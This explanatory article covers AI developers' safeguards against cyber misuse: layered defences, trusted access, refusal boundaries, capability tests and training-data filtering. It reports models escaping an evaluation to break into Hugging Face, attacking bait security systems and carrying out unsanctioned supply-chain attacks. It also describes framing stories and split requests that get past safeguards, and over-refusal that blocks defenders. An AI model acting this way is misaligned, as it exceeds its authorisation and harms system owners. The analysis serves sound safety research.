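# Safeguards against cyber misuse of AI models: layered defences, verified access and work with outside security experts

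## Why cyber misuse calls for several safeguards

Safeguards against cyber misuse are the measures AI developers take to keep their models from helping people break into computer systems, while keeping the models useful to the people who protect those systems. Developers train models to decline certain requests, run automated filters on inputs and outputs, check the identity of users who want fuller access, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. The risk has grown as models have become more skilled. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Path to Astra* that its model GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This skill is equally useful to people repairing those systems and people trying to break into them.

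### One request, two possible senders

Suppose someone hands an AI model the source code of a web shop and asks it to find the security flaws. The model finds a mistake in the login page that lets any visitor read other customers' orders. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should not allow. If the sender maintains the shop, the next step is a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. An intruder who has got hold of the code would want an exploit instead: code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to gain access or control. If the maker of the software does not yet know about the flaw, so that no fix exists, it is a zero-day. (Usage of that last term is loose. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three common meanings of "zero-day exploit" alone.)

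The model may also act as an AI agent, which means it works in a loop with tools. It opens files, runs programs and uses the results to choose its next step. An agent could write and test a patch for the maintainer, or write an exploit for the intruder and try it on the live shop.

A defender and an attacker can send the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may lead to a repair or to a break-in. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that nobody can reliably deduce a user's intent from the request alone.

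Asking users to explain their requests is a weak safeguard because anyone can invent an explanation. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions, with different opening remarks. All three refused one and carried out the other. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a student competition in which every participant was defending a system with permission. Models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned this permission and 11.6% of those that did not. Some of that gap could arise because people may mention permission more often when making sensitive requests. But when the researchers removed the mention from the same prompts, refusals fell to 13.7%, so mentioning permission itself seems to have made the models more likely to refuse.

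*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by adding plausible backgrounds to requests, such as a lab assignment or a penetration test (an authorised trial attack) for a client. Three of the five models barely reacted. Claude Opus 5.5 became less willing to help with safe requests, while GPT-5.6 Terra became more willing to help with risky ones, and its rate of correct refusals fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%, depending on the story. If a plausible story makes a model more willing to help, an intruder can use the same story, so evidence about who is asking has to come from outside the conversation. This is the reasoning behind trusted access, which gives wider permissions to users whose identity and defensive purpose the developer has checked.

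### Why not remove the knowledge?

Knowledge of cyberattacks is dual use, meaning that it serves both defence and attack. If a developer kept it out of a model, or blocked every request that touched on it, defenders would find it harder to stop attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automated vulnerability discovery and incident response draw on many of the same methods as attackers' tools, and warns that overly broad restrictions can slow the spread of defensive technology.

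There is also no clear point at which defensive work ends. Saebo and colleagues divide the work into three stages, using an old flaw in the programming language PHP as an example. Analysis explains what is wrong in the code. A proof of concept shows that the flaw is real, in this case by making PHP crash. An exploit uses the flaw to take control of the server. Maintainers need the middle stage to confirm the bug and check that a patch works, but some proofs of concept are nearly finished exploits. When the researchers gave one open-weight model (a model whose parameters anyone can download and run) proofs of concept from the most dangerous of their four grades, it produced working exploits in 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without them. Grading the danger is hard even for specialists. Three security experts rated each proof of concept, and pairs of them agreed on whether it was safe or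 risky only 82.4% of the time.

Most developers of closed models have set a low threshold for refusing requests. Five of the seven closed models in the test refused every risky request, and also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The most helpful of the five, GPT-6 Astra, in effect refused requests based on the type of task and hardly at all on the danger. It answered almost all requests for analysis but refused every request for a proof of concept, including the 157 that the experts had rated as lower risk.

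Guardrails that block attackers can also block defenders, as happened in July 2026 after an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the intruder was its own models, which had got loose during an evaluation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to reconstruct the intrusion by sending a log of more than 17,000 events to commercial frontier models. The providers' guardrails blocked the material because it was full of real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models, but the incident does count against relying on one blunt measure.

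### OpenAI's plan of December 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, published on 10 December 2025, is an early public statement of the alternative. The scores of OpenAI's models in capture-the-flag exercises, which are practice hacking contests, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company therefore decided to plan as though each new model could reach "High", the capability rating at which its own rules require stronger safeguards.

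According to the plan, cybersecurity touches almost every field, so neither restricting knowledge nor vetting users would be enough alone. The limits of restricting knowledge follow from the dual-use problem. Vetting would also fall short because many people who secure software are ordinary programmers and administrators, and a scheme that helped only vetted specialists would leave them out.

The plan builds on the security of OpenAI's own systems, which includes access controls (rules on who may reach what), hardened infrastructure, egress controls (limits on what may leave the network) and monitoring. Teams support these controls by detecting and responding to intrusions, gathering intelligence on attackers and watching for insiders who might do harm.

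OpenAI adds three further layers to that foundation. It trains its models to refuse clear cyber abuse, or to respond to it safely, while still helping with defence and education. It runs detection systems across its products that can block an answer, send the request to a safer or less capable model, or pass the case on for enforcement, where automated systems and people review it. It also hires outside red teams, experts who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. They try to get past all the defences together, as a determined and well-funded adversary would.

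OpenAI also announced plans to work with people outside the company, including a trusted access programme for defenders and an advisory group called the Frontier Risk Council. Aardvark, an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities and proposes patches, was already in private testing, and OpenAI planned to offer it free to some open-source projects. Through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, the company would work with rival developers on a shared understanding of how attackers might use AI.

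OpenAI wrote that no system can guarantee complete prevention of cyber misuse without severely impairing defensive uses. The company aimed to reduce risk and accepted that some misuse would get through.

The plan included no estimate of how much misuse would get through, no miss rate for any layer and no target. Its third layer, a red team, finds holes in the other two but does not stop attacks as they happen. Safeguards on a model also cover only part of the problem. Jon Abbott, head of the security company ThreatAware, told Infosecurity Magazine, for *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, that the best defence would still be getting the fundamentals right, which is advice to the owners of the systems under attack.

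### What a second layer is worth

This approach is called defence in depth. It uses several safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. It is much older than AI. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes related ideas from chemical plants, nuclear weapon design and aviation, where people use the Swiss cheese model. In that model, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

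The benefit of a second layer of safeguards depends on how often it misses the same attempts as the first. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 attempts at misuse face two layers, each of which would miss 10% of them on its own. The first layer lets 100 attempts through. If the layers fail independently, meaning that getting past the first doesn't change an attempt's chances against the second, the second misses about 10 of those 100, for a joint miss rate of 1%. But if both layers miss exactly the same attempts, all 100 get through and the joint miss rate is 10%, the same as with one layer.

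In general:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

If a developer publishes only the separate miss rate of each layer, readers can't tell how correlated the layers' failures are. For two layers that each have a 10% miss rate, a correlation of 0.2 between their failures gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.09, or 2.8%, nearly three times the rate for independent layers. The gap grows with more layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. The paper covers the alignment of AI systems in general and tentatively concludes that many alignment techniques share ways of failing.

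Cyber safeguards that rely on the same evidence may fail together. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its safeguards should prevent. One that presents an attack as routine maintenance may well fool both the model and a filter that reads the same text, especially if the developer trained the two on similar examples. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this point about software that AI models write, defend and test, where stages built from the same kind of model tend to miss the same flaws. An identity check uses different evidence, so clever wording won't get past it. A stolen account would, but the filter might still stop the attack. A mediocre safeguard that checks something new can therefore add more protection than a good one that repeats an existing check.

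Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. If an attacker has a 1% chance of getting past both layers on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accounts for this in a test that the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. Repeated attempts are also a strong reason to monitor accounts, because suspending an account after a few suspicious attempts reduces the number an attacker can make.

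Adding layers also blocks more legitimate requests from defenders. If each of two layers wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate requests, again independently, together they block 9.75%. A developer can keep adding layers until almost no attack gets through, but the product may be of little use for security work well before then. This arithmetic is behind OpenAI's admission about complete prevention.

### The path of a request

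Services differ in detail, but a request to a leading closed model passes through the safeguards in roughly this order.

1. The account comes first. Its access level determines which models the user can reach and how strict the safeguards are. In Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, OpenAI gives verified users models that refuse less.
2. Classifiers, automated systems that sort requests, answers or internal model states by risk, can stop a request at once. In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, 863 of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals were immediate.
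3. If the request gets that far, the model's own training comes into play, and it may decline. This was rare in the same tests. Provider filters and switches to a weaker model accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, which says little about how well the models would have refused unaided, since the filters usually acted first.
4. Classifiers keep checking while the model works, and may cut it off or hand the task to a less capable fallback model. A late stop can come too late: in 12 cases, two older models had already left a working proof of concept or exploit behind when the refusal came.
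5. Afterwards, the developer looks for patterns across an account's requests. Linder and colleagues point out that an attacker can split an operation into small pieces, each harmless to look at, and a check on single requests will miss this.

Red teams and outside partners also test the safeguards and use the models to find and fix flaws. The safeguards depend on keeping the model itself secure, because a thief with a copy of its parameters could run it without any of these checks.

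## The capability tests that trigger stronger safeguards

Developers decide how much protection a model needs by testing what it can do with few or no safeguards. They give it hacking tasks, compare the results with thresholds they set in advance, and strengthen the safeguards if the model crosses one. OpenAI's thresholds come from its Preparedness Framework, a policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, first published in December 2023.

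### High and Critical

The lower of OpenAI's two cyber thresholds is High. As OpenAI defined it in the plan of December 2025, a High model can develop working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely, or it can give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical, the level above, if it meets either of two conditions:

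- Working alone, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems that are in real use, and build working exploits for them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets.

A hardened system is one whose makers or owners have added protections and closed the easy ways in. A model that helps a skilled attacker through a difficult intrusion may be rated High. A Critical model could carry out the whole intrusion once given a goal.

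OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation at the time, so models can be dangerous well before release.

Other developers' policies differ. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a single cyber level, for models that give attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as a capability to keep investigating. Both texts predate the 2026 models discussed below. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what people worry about but harder to test, since the harm depends on who the attackers are and how well their targets defend themselves. OpenAI's conditions describe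 things a model either does or fails to do in a laboratory, though words such as "many" and "hardened" leave much to judgement.

### The ratings of 2026

OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026. This does not mean the model was proved to have reached that level, because the company had already decided to plan as though each new model could. In July, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It placed Sol, the strongest of the three, below Critical in a statement in Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026).

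On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. Without waiting for a firmer answer, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after more testing, it said it believed Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

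OpenAI can release a model rated Critical only after concluding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the final decision, which is a good reason to examine the evidence in detail.

GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra specialised for security research, followed on 5 November. OpenAI rated it Critical too, up from High for its predecessor GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that on 17 November the company gave the same rating to both GPT-6.2 models. One of them belongs to the cheaper Sol line, which received OpenAI's highest rating eleven weeks after the flagship did.

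### How OpenAI tested Astra

The capture-the-flag scores that had alarmed OpenAI in 2025 were not useful for rating Astra, because models had become so good at these exercises that the results no longer distinguished between them. OpenAI retired the test. Its replacements included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into an exploit.

ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it and the usual development tools, but no proof of concept. Automatic checks award up to 16 marks for progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, which counts as fully solved if any attempt reaches that last stage.

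Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspects contamination, meaning that the model had seen relevant material in training. In one task, OpenAI found that Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control. The exploit was real, but it was poor evidence of skill with unfamiliar code.

OpenAI therefore built a second version, the "internal port", from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. That is a big drop, though probably not all of it is because Astra couldn't recall the flaws from training. OpenAI described the newer results as rates of full code execution, whereas the older score gives credit for the best of five attempts, so the two percentages may not be comparable.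 Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new flaws while producing far less text. It also found and used two zero-days during the test.

Other tests avoided the memory problem by using private or undisclosed material. SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. It uses 262 program files that its makers built from 19 private programs. With four attempts at each file, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. Sandbox Bench has 22 targets inspired by the software that OpenAI uses to contain its own models. All but one of the flaws in these targets were zero-days. Astra broke 10 of the targets and Sol broke one.

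In all these tests, the model had a fairly narrow task. For the Critical rating, OpenAI also had to find out whether Astra could attack a complete, hardened product alone. It gave the model a widely used browser and the kernel (the core) of a widely used operating system, with source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents working in parallel). Human experts watched for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

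Astra took 29 hours to develop a working exploit chain for the browser, a series of exploits that together escaped the sandbox that confines web pages. The experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the public product's protections, and asked Astra to adapt the chain to the official stable release. That took another 12 hours. Astra also turned an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control in less than 12 hours.

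These are the strongest results in OpenAI's case. They involved real products and new flaws, and the experts gave no technical help, although a person noticed the missing protections and set the second goal. However, OpenAI described only two targets and withheld their names to protect users who might not yet have a fix, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the targets were.

### Irregular's results and the word "hardened"

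OpenAI also commissioned tests from Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. Its FrontierCyber suite consists of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Nobody has planted a flaw in them, so the model has to find its own way in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the challenges, or 38%, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 15%. Success varied with the difficulty that Irregular had predicted:

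| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely deployed database and an up-to-date mobile device.

In a second suite, CyScenarioBench, the model has to plan and complete a long attack in many stages and recover when something goes wrong. Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios, and its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol. On shorter tasks, Astra had perfect scores for exploiting flaws and for simulated network attacks, but it scored 52% on evasion, barely above Sol's 51%.

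Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both of OpenAI's conditions for a Critical rating require success against hardened systems, so it would be hard to call Astra Critical on Irregular's results alone.

Both sets of results can still be right. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, and a product with its normal protections may count as hardened for OpenAI but not as "fully hardened" for Irregular. The configuration also makes a large difference. In the challenge where Astra exploited a browser, Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, and it noted that a complete attack would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox. In OpenAI's test, Astra did escape a sandbox. Differences in time and computing power may explain some of the remaining discrepancy.

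In September, the rating depended heavily on two tests that OpenAI ran itself. That is thin evidence, particularly for a condition that requires success in "many" critical systems, but the rating is easier to defend as a precaution. Rating a model too high would mean unnecessary friction for legitimate users, while rating it too low could leave a very capable attack tool with weak protection.

Later results made the rating more convincing. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Both projects have had years of scrutiny and hardening. But the Linux exploits only work if the attacker already has ordinary access to the machine, and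 GPT-6 Cyber had extra training for this work, so its results can't simply be credited to Astra.

### The British test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests a different skill by building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to get through by itself. Finding one flaw is rarely enough, because the model must also work out where it is, move from machine to machine and recover from its mistakes.

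The AI Security Institute's earlier cyber ranges were fairly easy targets. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network. The institute later reported that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts. The institute warned that these ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

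The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. This time there was no deliberate weak path for the model to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models still solved it in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

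GPT-6.2 Astra was also much faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run.

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but again no security team was watching and responding, so the result doesn't show whether the models could stay hidden on a live network. Irregular's flat evasion scores are a reason not to assume that they could. Thesis9 lists further limits. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than intended, roughly what an intruder would have with a foothold but no login details. The institute had switched off the models'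 cyber safeguards, so the runs measure what the safeguards have to contain and are weak evidence of what a member of the public could do.

The institute nevertheless concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly its second condition, a new attack carried out from start to finish on a hardened target. The evidence for that condition is much stronger than it was in September, because a government body designed the target and ran the test. The evidence still has a gap, because the unintended foothold meant the models did not have to break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the test.

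These tests all take place in artificial environments. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of trying frontier models in its own cyber defence, cautions that such tests give only a limited understanding of real-world use. They can overstate or understate what a model can do. A live defender might have stopped the models in Zero Energy, but the institute calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling" because a model that solves every run may be capable of more.

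### The harms OpenAI plans for

OpenAI uses a rating to determine when it needs stronger safeguards, and three catastrophic scenarios to determine which harms those safeguards must prevent. In the first, attackers develop a self-spreading exploit for a widely deployed system. In the second, they disrupt critical infrastructure, such as the control systems of industrial plants. In the third, a major intrusion into international financial systems causes billions of dollars in losses.

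For each scenario, OpenAI assesses whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, money or effort that attackers need. It considers both small and well-funded operations. The capability tests provide some of the evidence. For example, Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. More people can afford a cheaper attack, even if the strongest groups could already have carried it out.

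Because attackers can split an operation into harmless-looking steps, OpenAI judges the risk of the whole operation, across sessions, accounts and products. It also plans for attackers who reuse a successful jailbreak, keep trying after a refusal or take over a trusted user's account.

A model could also cause harm without any user asking for an attack. While pursuing an ordinary task, it might gain access it was not given, evade security controls or act against someone else's live system. OpenAI applies this part of its threat model during development as well as after release.

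The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is mixed. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left bait in the surrounding security systems to see whether they would attack those systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But on 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity, which targets the software or suppliers that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

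## Which requests models are trained to refuse

A developer can use a capability rating to judge how much protection a model needs, but it still has to decide which requests the model should decline. The refusal boundary is the line between requests a model is trained to answer and those it is trained to decline. It begins as a written policy. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a single Safeguards team develops the policy, influences how the models are trained, tests them for harmful outputs and enforces the policy in real time, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude*.

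### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic published a detailed list of cyber requests in four categories for Claude Fable 5. It wrote the list for the model's classifiers and describes safety training as a separate layer, so the model itself may not refuse exactly the same requests. The list still shows which requests the company considers acceptable and which it doesn't.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
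|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware development, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, moving from machine to machine inside a network, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large share as a precaution |
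| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits requests that offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use techniques for evading detection and moving data out of a network, but it prohibits both because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, users of the Opus and Sonnet models cannot unlock prohibited uses through the self-service application for wider access.

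Blocking the high-risk category affects honest users more, because the category includes much of a penetration tester's daily work. Anthropic says the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in who is doing the work and under what authority. Neither can be reliably established from a conversation, so Anthropic aims to block the whole category in Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to known good actors.

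The policy classifies each task involving the web shop's faulty login page separately. Repairing the flaw once it is known is benign. Finding it is low-risk if other widely available models could find it too, but high-risk if finding it would normally take a top expert. Writing an exploit for it is high-risk in either case.

The rule for finding flaws is awkward to apply because the classifier has to allow or block a search before anyone knows how well hidden the flaw is. The boundary also moves as rival models improve. They will find more of the flaws that only Fable 5 could find before, and Anthropic will have less reason to block the search.

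Safeguards can also block work that a provider's policy allows. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign, but Hugging Face's staff were doing this kind of work in July when commercial providers' guardrails blocked them. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a block does not by itself mean that a user has broken the rules.

### OpenAI's looser and tighter limits

OpenAI can block requests that its model is not trained to refuse. It trains Astra to decline work that its safety policy disallows, but its standard policy allows a good deal of dual-use work. Automated monitors then apply further restrictions to users outside the trusted access programme. OpenAI says these monitors block, for example, large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of exploit chains.

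The wording of a policy is a poor guide to what an unverified user will get. OpenAI's written limit looks looser than Anthropic's because it mentions scale and chaining, while Anthropic's lists exploit development of any kind. But Astra refused every request for a proof of concept in the tests by Saebo and colleagues.

Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Google also offers the most cyber-capable configuration of Gemini 3.8 Flash only through a separate access tier.

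### How training turns a policy into behaviour

Refusal training needs examples of the situations the policy covers, which include both chats and agent tasks. Since the launch of GPT-5.5, OpenAI has added simulated agent tasks built from records of real cyber-related use. It calls these tasks semi-synthetic and considers them much more realistic than its earlier, fully invented ones.

The simulations matter because an agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable. For example, the web shop's owner might ask an agent to test the login page, and the agent might find a password for another company's server. It could log in to that server, look around and then write a harmless report about the login page. Someone who graded only the report would find nothing wrong. OpenAI therefore trains the model to be safe in both its actions and its responses.

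In its evaluations, OpenAI scores each attempt from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe and allowed). The attempts come from three sources of real chats, two of synthetic agent tasks and three of semi-synthetic agent tasks. OpenAI averages across the sources so that a very large collection of easy chats doesn't outweigh poor results on agent tasks. It also uses scores in reinforcement learning, which trains its reasoning models by making high-scoring behaviour more likely.

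A model that refuses a plainly worded request may still comply when someone disguises the request. OpenAI uses adversarial training to address this. Attacker models, such as its automated red-teaming system GPT-Red, produce jailbreaks, and OpenAI trains the main model to resist them. The attackers can produce far more variations than human testers, but this training may work less well against tricks the attackers never try.

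All this pushes the model towards refusing, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. OpenAI therefore also measures how often its models refuse legitimate requests. Across safety topics overall, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than the GPT-5.6 models and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. But the two goals can still conflict. In biology, Astra's safety score on the most severe prompts rose to 0.998 from GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.943, while its score for answering benign prompts fell to 0.978 from 0.989. If these scores are rates, wrongful refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%.

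OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two layers are less likely to fail on the same requests. The same precaution would be valuable for cyber safeguards.

### A stricter boundary for riskier accounts

OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more conservative cyber boundary that the company can switch on selectively. Under this boundary, the model refuses most of the dual-use work that the standard policy typically allows. OpenAI applies the boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and gives its monitoring systems more context for those users so that the systems can catch abuse spread over several conversations.

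The second boundary lets OpenAI be strict with a few accounts without making the model less useful to everyone else. OpenAI trained a similar boundary for biology, and Astra scored 0.977 for safe answers with it switched on.

The stricter boundary depends on OpenAI judging the account correctly. An attacker who opens a new account may start under the standard boundary because the account has no suspicious history yet. An honest researcher may look suspicious just for doing their job, because the patterns OpenAI watches for include repeated attempts to chain exploits and large-scale vulnerability research. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a "coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag some valuable defensive work. OpenAI may then invite the user to apply for trusted access, which helps only if the user qualifies.

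### What the 91.5% measures

OpenAI tested the trained refusals on their own by giving its models a fixed set of adversarial cyber prompts without the classifiers and other safeguards that it uses in production. The results show the share of attacks in which each model refused to give unsafe help:

| Model | Refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
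| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |

The attacks succeeded 41% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra. The confidence intervals are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Astra still did worse on cyber than on the other subjects. It refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the prompts in each of the four sets about biology and violence.

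Astra's improvement carried over to at least one attacker that had produced none of its training data. OpenAI took half the test prompts from this attacker to check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise the attackers from its training. The published refusal rate of 91.5% combines both halves, but even if Astra refused every prompt in the familiar half, it must have refused 83% of the others.

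Attacker models wrote the test prompts to get past GPT models, and OpenAI says the test was designed to jailbreak the earlier ones, so these percentages don't describe ordinary traffic. Most people who ask about security don't attempt jailbreaks. The earlier models' low scores therefore don't mean that they gave unsafe help in 41% of everyday cyber conversations, and Astra's score doesn't mean that it turns away nine out of ten people with a security question.

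A high score could also reflect excessive caution rather than robustness, because the set contained only prompts that the model should refuse. Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 model, scored nearly eight points higher than GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

The test overstates the success rate of real attacks in one way and understates it in another. It leaves out the classifiers, which a real attacker must also get past, but it counts each prompt only once, and a real attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's training, five attempts would give a 36% chance of at least one success. Refusal training of this quality is useful as one layer but would be a weak defence alone.

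### Leaving cyberattack material out of training

Refusal training teaches a model when to decline but leaves its skill in place. A developer can instead try to keep the model from developing the skill, by removing the material it would learn from. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rising steadily during training. The company traced the rise to security tasks in its reinforcement learning and to security content in the general data for mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training and its final tuning. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but this seems too charitable to the company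 because the training included security tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its own choosing on the target. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

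Filtering the data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unfiltered version had gained 57.2 points on K3, and filtering undid only about a sixth of that gain. Most of the improvement probably came from better general skill at programming and long tasks, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

The timing may also have limited the effect. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it started with any security knowledge K3 already had. Filtering from the start might achieve more, but it would require training a new model of nearly 3 trillion parameters.

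K3 could already do harm. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government testers judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once someone had directed it and given it initial access. A model that scores 81% where K3 scored 33.3% is far from safe.

Moonshot's stated aim, however, was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it did not promise a safe model. It said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard is relative, like Anthropic's rule for finding flaws, and has the same weakness. Whenever the leading closed models improve, Moonshot can release a more dangerous model and still meet the standard.

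### The cost to defenders

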